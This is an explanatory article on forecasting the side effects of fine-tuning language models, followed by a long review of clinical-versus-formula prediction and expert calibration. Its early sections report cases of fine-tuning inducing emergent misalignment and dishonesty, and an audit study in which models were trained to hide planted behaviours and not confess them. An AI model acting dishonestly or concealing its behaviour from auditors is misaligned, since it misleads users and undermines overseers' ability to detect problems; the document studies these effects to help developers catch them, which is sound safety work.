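# Can language models forecast the side effects of fine-tuning before it happens?

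## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A company that wants a chatbot to answer in its house style or write better code usually fine-tunes an existing model instead of training a new one. Sometimes this also changes the model in ways unrelated to the company's goal. The question is whether a person or a language model can predict these side effects before training by reading the data.

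### Fine-tuning

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next word is. In supervised fine-tuning, the kind that matters most here, each training example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a fine-tuning service the company is winding down, describes a file with one example per line. In its sample file, users ask about the weather in various cities, and the correct response is a call to a weather-lookup function. The service accepts as few as ten examples, and the guide reports improvements with 50 to 100.

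Training runs through the file, often several times, and adjusts the weights to make each response more probable after its prompt. This makes all the features of the responses more probable, whether or not the developer intended them. For example, if the answers in a file of business advice also flatter the customer, training makes flattery more probable as well.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes them and learns a small correction instead. For each weight matrix $W$ that the developer chooses to adapt, training produces two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model then uses

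$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the correction takes $r(m+n)$ numbers in place of $mn$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion weights: LoRA trains 37.7 million numbers, about 0.02% of the total.

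Most experiments on forecasting side effects use LoRA, so it matters whether LoRA produces the same model as full fine-tuning. The two methods often perform equally well on the intended task. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found this for small and medium-sized instruction datasets. But its supervised experiments measured how well the model predicts text, not how its behaviour changes outside the task, which is where side effects occur. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA moves a model less far from its original behaviour. A forecaster that does well on LoRA runs might therefore do worse on full fine-tuning runs.

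### Side effects

A side effect is a change in behaviour that training causes but the developer did not mean the data to teach. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists some known cases. Training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour in many areas after fine-tuning on data that is flawed in one narrow way. Training on a business-skills dataset made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

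All training shifts behaviour a little, so researchers need a rule for when a shift counts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, study failure modes, which are single named kinds of bad behaviour such as sycophancy or deception. For each one, they ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning, 20 times per question, and count how often it picks the one bad answer. A rise counts if it is statistically significant and exceeds a threshold set from the same model's drift after fine-tuning on harmless factual questions. They added the threshold because, with 200 questions, a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Ye and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which a shift counts if the behaviour becomes more frequent than the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning. Some of the runs that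 count under one rule would not count under another, so a forecaster who does not know the rule is partly guessing which one applies.

Why do developers usually find side effects only after training? Partly because behaviour belongs to the trained model, and there is nothing to test until it exists. The other difficulty is knowing what to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) tells a harmless version of the story. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. No evaluation had flagged it. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the resulting check. Months later the company traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblins. By then GPT-5.5 was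 already in training. (The reward belonged to reinforcement learning, where the model's own outputs earn scores, but OpenAI also found goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.)

A forecast concerns a dataset, a model and a training recipe together, because the data alone does not always determine the side effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases. Some of the outcome is probably also chance, since Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets did not reproduce their side effect when the team repeated the fine-tuning.

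### Four ways to learn of a side effect

In a judgment forecast, a person or a language model reads the evidence and states a conclusion, with no fixed rule for combining the evidence. The forecaster needs the training data and, ideally, a description of the model, but not its weights. This method also takes the least work. The machine-learning researchers whom Ye and colleagues recruited took a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset, and Chen and colleagues showed language models 100 training examples and asked for a probability.

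A formula forecast computes the prediction from measured inputs by a fixed rule. One common rule is logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights are normally fitted to past runs with known outcomes, and producing those runs is the main expense. Chen and colleagues fitted their formula on 154 pairings of a model with a dataset, fine-tuning the model on the dataset in every pairing, and they call fine-tuning the dominant cost of building their benchmark. Once the weights are fitted, a new forecast requires only measuring its inputs. An input can itself be a judgment, such as a language model's rating of how harmful the data looks, as long as a fixed rule combines the inputs.

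An internals-based forecast uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or its gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights), measured before training. It requires the training data and the weights, so for most commercial models only the developer can make one. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over a dataset, add that average back in while the model, not yet fine-tuned, answers test questions, and see how the answers change. For the model Qwen3-14B and a dataset that induces a fondness for pandas, this took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, against 2,519 for the fine-tuning itself. That saves about 35 minutes, so the savings would matter financially only for larger runs or when screening many datasets. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals,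 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that nearly all demonstrations that an internal change gives early warning of a behavioural one are retrospective, meaning that researchers identified the signal after training had finished and then looked for it in saved earlier versions of the model.

An audit tests or inspects the fine-tuned model after training. By then the developer has paid for the run and the flawed model exists. An audit can work without the training data, though. For example, *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) presents a tool that looks for side effects by comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. Its subtitle uses the word "predicting", but the method is an audit because it needs the finished model.

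Audits are not a fully reliable standard for scoring forecasts, because an auditor who starts with no idea of what to look for can miss a lot. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. A language-model agent then investigated each model, writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) before offering up to ten guesses about the behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 58% of runs with the best tool, and in 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. An accidental side effect may be easier to find, because the model has not been trained not to confess it.

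### What a forecast is for

A developer who gets a worrying forecast can cancel the run, edit the data, or train anyway and test the model for the predicted problem.

To decide whether to cancel a fine-tuning run, a developer needs a probability to weigh against the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, which are rarely equally bad. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work by researchers who forecast whether a model would memorise a given text. Those researchers argued for catching as many cases as possible, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used for a trial run. A false alarm about side effects can do more harm, because the developer may give up a useful dataset.

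A single probability for the whole dataset does not identify which rows a developer should remove. Chen and colleagues therefore pass their forecaster's reasoning to a classifier that reads the rows one by one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses model internals to list the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses in paired data, so that a developer can filter the data or change the reward before training starts.

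Forecasts need the least accuracy when they are used to choose what to test after fine-tuning. The forecaster only has to put the likely problems near the top of the list, and a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test.

All of this is easier when the problem already has a name. Chen and colleagues ask yes-or-no questions about 16 named failure modes. Some of Ye and colleagues' language-model forecasters pick one behaviour from a list. Another writes down four guesses, and a separate model scores how close the nearest guess comes to the intended behaviour. This open format is closer to the developer's real situation, but it is awkward to score because there are no past frequencies for an effect that nobody has thought of. A correct guess can also be marked wrong, because most of these datasets induce more than one behaviour and only the intended one counts. Nobody at OpenAI had listed goblins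 as a possible side effect, and a high score on 16 named failure modes is weak evidence that the same forecaster would have thought of them.

### Scoring a forecast

In an invented example, a developer plans ten fine-tuning runs, and four forecasters each state a probability of a side effect for every run. The developer then trains all ten models, and only runs 1 and 2 produce the side effect. In the two accuracy columns, a probability of 50% or more counts as a "yes".

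| Forecaster | Runs 1 and 2 (side effect) | Runs 3 to 10 (none) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0%, 0% | 0% each | 80% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Constant 20% | 20%, 20% | 20% each | 80% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Alarmist | 90%, 90% | 60% each | 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Careful reader | 60%, 30% | 40% once, 10% seven times | 90% | 75% | 0.94 | 0.09 |

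The base rate is how often the outcome occurs across comparable cases. Here it is 2 in 10, or 20%.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the yes or no was right. It is nearly useless on its own when an outcome is rare, because a forecaster can score well by always answering "no". If 20% of cases show the side effect, that forecaster is 80% accurate. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, about 22% of the test cases show the side effect, so always answering "no" is about 78% accurate.

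Balanced accuracy fixes this by giving both kinds of case equal weight. It averages the share of side effects that the forecaster caught and the share of clean runs that the forecaster cleared. Always saying "no" catches no side effects and clears every clean run, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The careful reader caught one of the two side effects and cleared all eight clean runs, for a score of 75%. The score also depends on the cut-off for a "yes". If 25% were enough, the careful reader would catch both side effects but also raise one false alarm, and balanced accuracy would rise to 94%.

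AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the forecaster gives a random case with the side effect a higher probability than a random case without it, with ties counting half. It needs no cut-off. Two affected runs and eight clean ones make 16 pairs. The careful reader orders all but one correctly, giving 30% to the affected run and 40% to the clean one in the remaining pair, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. A constant forecast ties every pair and scores 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

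The Brier score looks at the probabilities themselves. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the side effect occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The constant 20% forecast is off by 0.8 on two runs and by 0.2 on eight, so it scores $(2 \times 0.64 + 8 \times 0.04)/10 = 0.16$. A constant 50% forecast would score 0.25 whatever happened, and papers often quote that number as the score to beat. A constant forecast of the base rate is harder to beat. At the 22% base rate in Chen and colleagues' test, it would score about 0.17, so a forecaster who scored 0.20 on that test would be doing worse than someone who knew only the base rate.

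Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 30% of the things a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. The alarmist in the table ranks the runs perfectly, with both affected runs above all eight clean ones, but is poorly calibrated. It gave eight runs a 60% chance of the side effect, and none of them showed it. Its Brier score of 0.29 is the worst of the four, worse even than always saying "no". The alarmist's ranking would help a developer who only wanted to know which models to test first, but a developer who cancelled every run with a forecast risk above 50% would cancel all ten. The constant 20% forecast is perfectly calibrated on these runs, but it can't rank them because it gives every run the same probability.

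Bad calibration is often the easier fault to fix. Anyone with a long enough record of the alarmist's past forecasts and their outcomes could learn to read "60%" as "almost certainly fine". Ten runs are too few for this kind of correction. The careful reader said 60% only once, and a single case is not enough to judge whether 60% was the right number.

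## Clinicians against formulas: seventy years of comparisons

Psychologists have long argued over whether an experienced professional or a simple formula is better at predicting what people will do. Parole researchers were comparing the two in the 1920s, and Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) made the dispute famous. In this literature, a "clinical" prediction is any forecast based on a professional's judgment, including that of an admissions officer or a parole board. An "actuarial" or "statistical" prediction comes from a formula.

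### The comparisons

Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, found about 20 studies in which professionals and a formula had predicted the same outcomes. The formula did at least as well in practically all of them. In one, from 1943, Theodore Sarbin used a formula to predict the grades of first-year students at the University of Minnesota from their high-school rank and their score on an aptitude test. The university's counsellors made their predictions from the same information, plus further test results and an interview with each student. Sarbin measured success by correlation, which is 0 when forecasts have no linear relation to outcomes and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. The formula reached 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, and the counsellors reached 0.35 and 0.69. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports no significant difference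 between the two. Even with equal accuracy, the formula had the advantage, because the interviews cost far more than the arithmetic.

In an essay two years after the book, Meehl (1956) still held that clinicians have unique abilities, but he did not think these abilities showed in straight prediction.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes searched the literature again 25 years after Meehl's book and reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that he had found no study in which judgment beat a formula when both used the same codable inputs. Ten years later, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and reached much the same conclusion. They said that in a fair comparison both sides should have the same information and the formula should be tested on new cases, because a formula looks too accurate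 on the cases used to set its weights.

In a meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled the results of 136 studies that compared formulas with professional judgment on human health or behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had reported in 1996 that 64 studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 were close to a tie, and 8 clearly favoured the professionals. Professional judgment therefore roughly matched or beat the formula in slightly more than half of the studies. The formula's advantage did not depend much on the type of judge or the judge's experience.

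Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) extracted 92 effect sizes from 67 studies of mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years. In the most stringent set, with 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* gives their figure for violent or criminal behaviour as 17%.

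These margins are modest, but they matter when someone makes thousands of similar decisions. A clinic with 30 patients a year would struggle to notice them. Surprisingly, trained people with years of experience rarely predicted more accurately than a weighted sum.

### Why formulas win

A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but people don't, because they get tired or distracted, or have just seen an unusual case. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) measured how much this inconsistency reduces their accuracy. Meehl had earlier asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. This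 produced a model of each psychologist that applied their usual weights in the same way to every patient.

Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. Most still did so when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. An equation splits a judge's correlation with the truth, $r_a$, into two parts:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

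Here $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ shows whether the judge's departures from the usual weights contain information about the patient. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08.

The first part is 0.24 and the second is about 0.05, for a total near the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so $R_s$ becomes 1, the second part becomes 0, and the correlation is $G R_e$, or 0.31. The psychologists' departures from their own rule therefore raised the correlation by about 0.05, but their inconsistency lowered it by 0.07.

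Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also cancels much of the noise, but it requires 29 people to judge every case. The average reached 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling the average brought no further gain. The best individual psychologist reached 0.39, and a formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44.

An invented example shows how a judge whose weights are right on average can still predict less accurately than a crude rule. An admissions officer rates applicants on a test score, grades and letters of reference. These three cues are uncorrelated, and each is measured in standard deviations from the average. Their correlations with later success are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the best weights are in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2. The officer's weights average exactly 4, 3 and 2, but each varies from file to file with a standard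 deviation of 2.

Suppose one applicant is a standard deviation above average on the test and average on everything else, and another is a standard deviation above average only in grades. With weights of 4 on the test and 3 on grades, they should score 4 and 3. If the officer happens to give the test a weight of 2 while reading the first file, the scores are 2 and 3, and the weaker applicant ranks higher.

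For fixed weights $w_i$ and cue correlations $r_i$, the correlation between forecast and success is

$$r = \frac{\sum w_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}}$$

The officer's drift leaves the numerator at 2.9 on average, but it adds 4 for each cue to the original 29 under the square root.

| Forecaster | Weights on test, grades, letters | Calculation | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights | 4, 3, 2 | 2.9 / √29 | 0.54 |
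| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 / √3 | 0.52 |
| Admissions officer | 4, 3, 2 on average, with drift | 2.9 / √(29 + 12) | 0.45 |

Weighting the cues equally, without using what the officer knows about which one matters most, loses only 0.02, while the officer's drift loses 0.09. With these numbers, a drift of about 0.85 would already put the officer behind equal weights.

Real judges also have imperfect average weights. Dawes compared several ways of choosing weights for the same cues. His random weights are random in size only, since he always gave each cue the sensible sign, such as a plus for high grades. These are the correlations with the true outcomes:

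| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
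| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges. This is awkward for experts, because it suggests that those models had mostly captured the direction of each cue. Equal weights did better still. In the ellipse experiment, the true rule multiplied the cues together in pairs, but adding them up gave a correlation of 0.97.

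The exact weights in a weighted sum often matter little, because different sums of the same cues tend to agree. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones when there are few cases, because the fitting picks up accidents of the sample. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights are worth using only with at least 15 to 20 past cases per cue. The grade studies had 90 students and 10 cues. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 cues, and fitted weights easily outperformed equal ones.

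The 0.19 in the faculty ratings row deserves some suspicion. It comes from an admissions committee, and Dawes could compare only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also chosen who got in. A committee's ratings vary less among students it has already selected for looking good, and they tend to correlate less with later success than they would among all applicants.

Judges also make errors when they neglect base rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will become violent, and a warning sign is present in 80% of those patients and in 20% of the others. The sign is present in 40 patients who will become violent and 190 who won't, so a patient with the sign has about a 17% chance of becoming violent. Someone who thinks only about the 80% will badly overestimate the danger. A formula fitted to a representative set of past outcomes accounts for the base rate. Base-rate neglect can't explain Goldberg's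 result, though, because correlation ignores whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. It matters when forecasters have to answer yes or no, or to state probabilities.

Professionals also get poor feedback on their predictions. A psychologist who predicts that a caller will attempt suicide may never learn what happened. Some predictions also help cause the outcome they predict. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip, serves the table less attentively and then gets a poor tip. Admissions officers see the applicants they chose do well after years of good teaching, but never see how the rejected applicants would have done. Fitting a formula requires someone to record outcomes systematically, which professionals seldom do for their own forecasts.

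*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a more general explanation from statistical decision theory. Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable information, and a score averaged over many cases. Under those conditions, if 70% of the cases with identical records end in relapse, nobody using only those records can do better on average for that group than by always predicting relapse. A formula with enough past cases approaches this limit, and a human judge can at best match it. To beat the formula, the judge would need information missing from the record, a question without a short list of answers, or a reason to care about something other than the average.

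### Collecting information and combining it

A formula can still rely on experts. In an early comparison, psychiatric staff and a formula predicted which patients would improve after shock therapy, and the formula was much more accurate. Its inputs were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in everyday work. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, since staff also judged, at a meeting, whether the patients had improved.

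Jack Sawyer made the general point in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966), a review of 45 studies. He separated two jobs that earlier writers had often run together, collecting the information and combining it. Either a person or a fixed procedure can do each job. For university admissions, that gives four arrangements:

| | A person combines | A rule combines |
|---|---|---|
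| **A person collects** | An interviewer meets the applicant and predicts success | An interviewer rates motivation and maturity, and a formula adds up the ratings |
| **A test or record supplies the data** | An expert reads the scores and predicts success | A formula adds up the scores |

Sawyer found that rules combined information better than people did, whether the information had been collected by people or mechanically. Rules that used both kinds of information did best. On this evidence, professionals contribute most by turning their observations into ratings and letting a formula combine them. The formula can also include a professional's overall prediction, weighted by how accurate such predictions have been.

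In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. The doctors had identified features that mattered but failed to combine them into a rating that predicted survival.

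Dawes thought that people are generally good at choosing cues and at knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at weighing cues measured in different units. For example, one applicant might have a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another 680 and 3.7. To compare them, a judge has to know how widely scores and grades vary and how well each predicts success, and few judges know either.

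The separation also helps when people disagree about goals. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and civil-liberties groups objected to the injuries that the proposed one would cause. Both sides were arguing about particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which properties mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate every bullet on them, then weighted the properties equally. This produced a bullet with more stopping power than the one in use and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it. (The equal weights deserve only part of the credit. As Dawes notes, just eight bullets were not plainly inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight.)

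Daniel Kahneman describes a partial exception in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), from his time as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. Interviewers had been predicting recruits' success from a general impression, with almost no accuracy. Kahneman made them rate six traits one at a time, and the sum of the ratings did much better. To placate the interviewers, he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an intuitive score, which did about as well as the sum. So overall judgment can be useful, and it may improve a lot when a person has to record a judgment of each part first.

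The 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl describes a test of whether clinicians diagnose progressive brain dysfunction better when they see a formula's answer but make the decision themselves. The formula correctly identified 83% of new cases. Working from the same data, inexperienced clinicians identified 63% and experienced ones 58%. When they could also see the formula's conclusion, the inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, so both would still have done better by always following the formula.

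### Broken legs and trustworthy intuition

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula, even though nobody has studied how broken legs affect cinema attendance. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data, and their effect is obvious.

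Both sides accept this but disagree about how often professionals meet a real broken leg and how often they only think they have. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. Reversing its answers helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the judge picks. Reversals made at random would be wrong 80% of the time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and that the harmful ones outnumber the useful ones. Unlike a broken leg, most clinical "exceptions" are only weakly or uncertainly connected to the outcome.

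In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when intuition is worth trusting. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied experts at work, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain stable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who notice an infection in a premature baby before blood tests detect it can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do not.

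They also agreed that feeling confident is poor evidence that either condition holds. Even experts who meet both conditions may lose to a formula, because their attention sometimes lapses or because some cues are too faint for a person to learn.

Many psychologists thought the comparisons were rigged against clinicians. Giving both sides the same coded inputs leaves out what clinicians are supposed to be good at noticing. The 29 psychologists in Goldberg's data never met a patient, and had to give a fixed proportion of their ratings to each step of an 11-step scale. Robert Holt argued in 1970 that prediction may not be an important part of clinical judgment compared with understanding a patient.

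Studies have fairly tested the complaint about withheld information, and the results do not support it. Sarbin's counsellors had interviews and still did not predict better than a formula that used two numbers. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. Holt's point is harder to test, though Dawes replied that understanding should bring at least some ability to predict. When critics said that better judges or more important outcomes would reverse the results, he answered that they had had 25 years to produce an example.

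Criticism of the scoring is stronger. A doctor who sends every doubtful chest pain to hospital will have many false alarms but few missed heart attacks, so low accuracy need not mean bad judgment. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared rules with doctors' judgment on the same patients. It concluded that the differences probably came from different thresholds for calling a case positive, and that the better method depends on the benefits of a correct diagnosis and the harm of a false one. Some apparent wins for doctors or rules in medicine may therefore reflect only a different balance between false alarms and missed cases.

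### Bail and reoffending

Criminal courts are a good place to test both defences of judgment. A judge sees the defendant in person and may know things that the file leaves out, so broken-leg cases are possible. But feedback is slow, and it is one-sided because a judge who jails someone never learns whether release would have been safe.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Pennsylvania's parole system, where the parole board relied heavily on an interviewer's assessment. The interviewers' ratings correlated at most 0.06 with later failure on parole. A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still weak.

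In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant goes home before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. The researchers fitted a formula made of many small decision trees to several hundred thousand past cases. Comparing the formula with the judges was difficult because nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have returned to court if released.

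Their solution relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others but see a similar mix of defendants. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the formula choose which of them to jail until the total matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. Then they compared the remaining failures to appear with the stricter judge's. When they simulated replacing all the judges' decisions with the formula's, failures to appear could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

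The judges made their largest errors in the most dangerous cases. They released almost half of the defendants whom the formula placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The researchers also repeated Goldberg's exercise by building a model of the judges' own decisions, which did better than the judges. The model left out what judges saw in the courtroom, which should have made its decisions worse if judges had been using that information well. Judges may also have other aims, such as keeping a parent in work, which a score based on missed court dates does not measure.

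In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with no particular expertise predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts were using. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with seven facts such as age, sex and criminal record, and predicted whether each would be arrested again within two years. Individuals were right about 62% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 people was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the same defendants, and a formula with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, also reached 67%. The results therefore count more against COMPAS than against formulas in general, and they suggest that predictions from this kind of information are right about two times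 in three, whether people or formulas make them.

Participants in that experiment learned after each answer whether they had been right. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues varied this and other conditions. Under the original conditions, people and the formula again performed about equally well. In three other datasets the formulas did better, especially when participants received no immediate feedback. Formulas also did better when the descriptions contained more risk factors, which fits Dawes's view that people struggle to combine many cues. The results also support Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition, since amateurs kept up with a formula when they were corrected after each answer. Working judges don't get such rapid, repeated feedback.

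Courts usually give judges a score and let them depart from it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky, which made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail at first, then gradually moved back towards their old habits. Releases, missed court dates and crime before trial all rose only slightly. A simulation in which a formula replaces the judges, like the one for New York, can therefore greatly overstate how much a court will gain by giving judges scores.

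*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, is the most direct test of the broken-leg argument. It estimates whether bail judges made better or worse decisions when they overrode a formula's recommendations. Overrides made decisions worse for 90% of the judges, most of whom chose their exceptions no better than chance. The other 10% beat the formula when they overrode it. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the formula lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events. Some professionals can therefore recognise genuine exceptions, but a court would need a record of overrides and outcomes to identify them.

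## How far experts' stated probabilities can be trusted

A formula needs past cases with known outcomes, and sometimes there are almost none, as with accidents at a new kind of nuclear reactor. Governments and companies then often use expert elicitation, in which an analyst asks specialists for probabilities or ranges and combines the answers. A developer who asks a few researchers how likely a dataset is to make a model deceptive is running a small, informal elicitation. Its value depends on whether events that the specialists rate as 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

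### Calibration and feedback

In 1982, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the research on calibration and found that most people are overconfident. The review was part of a project for the US Navy, and *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on that project, gives typical figures. People state an average confidence of 80% but get 65% of the answers right. When they say they are certain, they are right about 80% of the time. Overconfidence gets worse as the questions get harder.

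People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When they gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside them 20 to 50% of the time, according to a summary of the review's 1981 version reposted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023).

Weather forecasters were the main exception. They estimate the chance of rain hundreds of times a year and soon learn whether it rained, which gives them the prompt, repeated feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for trustworthy intuition. This feedback may not be the whole explanation, though. Forecasters also seemed to avoid overconfidence when they gave temperature ranges, and the reviewers could not tell whether training, experience, special instructions or the subject itself was responsible.

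Without feedback, even a sensible forecaster can end up badly calibrated. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a new drug causes a rash in 10% of patients or in 50% of them. The doctor should give each patient a 30% chance of a rash, but after 100 patients the actual rate will be close to 10% or 50%, so 30% will look wrong either way. If the doctor sees each result before treating the next patient, the forecasts will soon move towards the right rate. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that forecasters who know all the earlier outcomes should always expect to be calibrated, while those who don't should expect it, on a set of similar events, only if they regard the events as independent. Someone who predicts side effects for dozens of datasets in one sitting also gets no feedback between forecasts, so one mistaken belief about how models generalise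 could distort them all.

Training helps a little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that people who had learned to give better probabilities on one task improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. In another experiment from the Navy project, eight academic experts on overconfidence answered 500 general-knowledge questions. They avoided overconfidence on average, apparently only because they had learned to state lower probabilities, but they were no better than untrained people at telling which of their answers were more likely to be right.

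In the studies that Perceptronics summarised, warning people about overconfidence or raising the stakes made no difference. Asking them to write down why their preferred answer might be wrong worked better and also seemed to increase the share of correct answers. Knowing the subject did not guarantee good calibration.

### Cooke's classical model

If some experts are much better calibrated than others, an analyst could test them first and give the better ones more weight. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this called the classical model.

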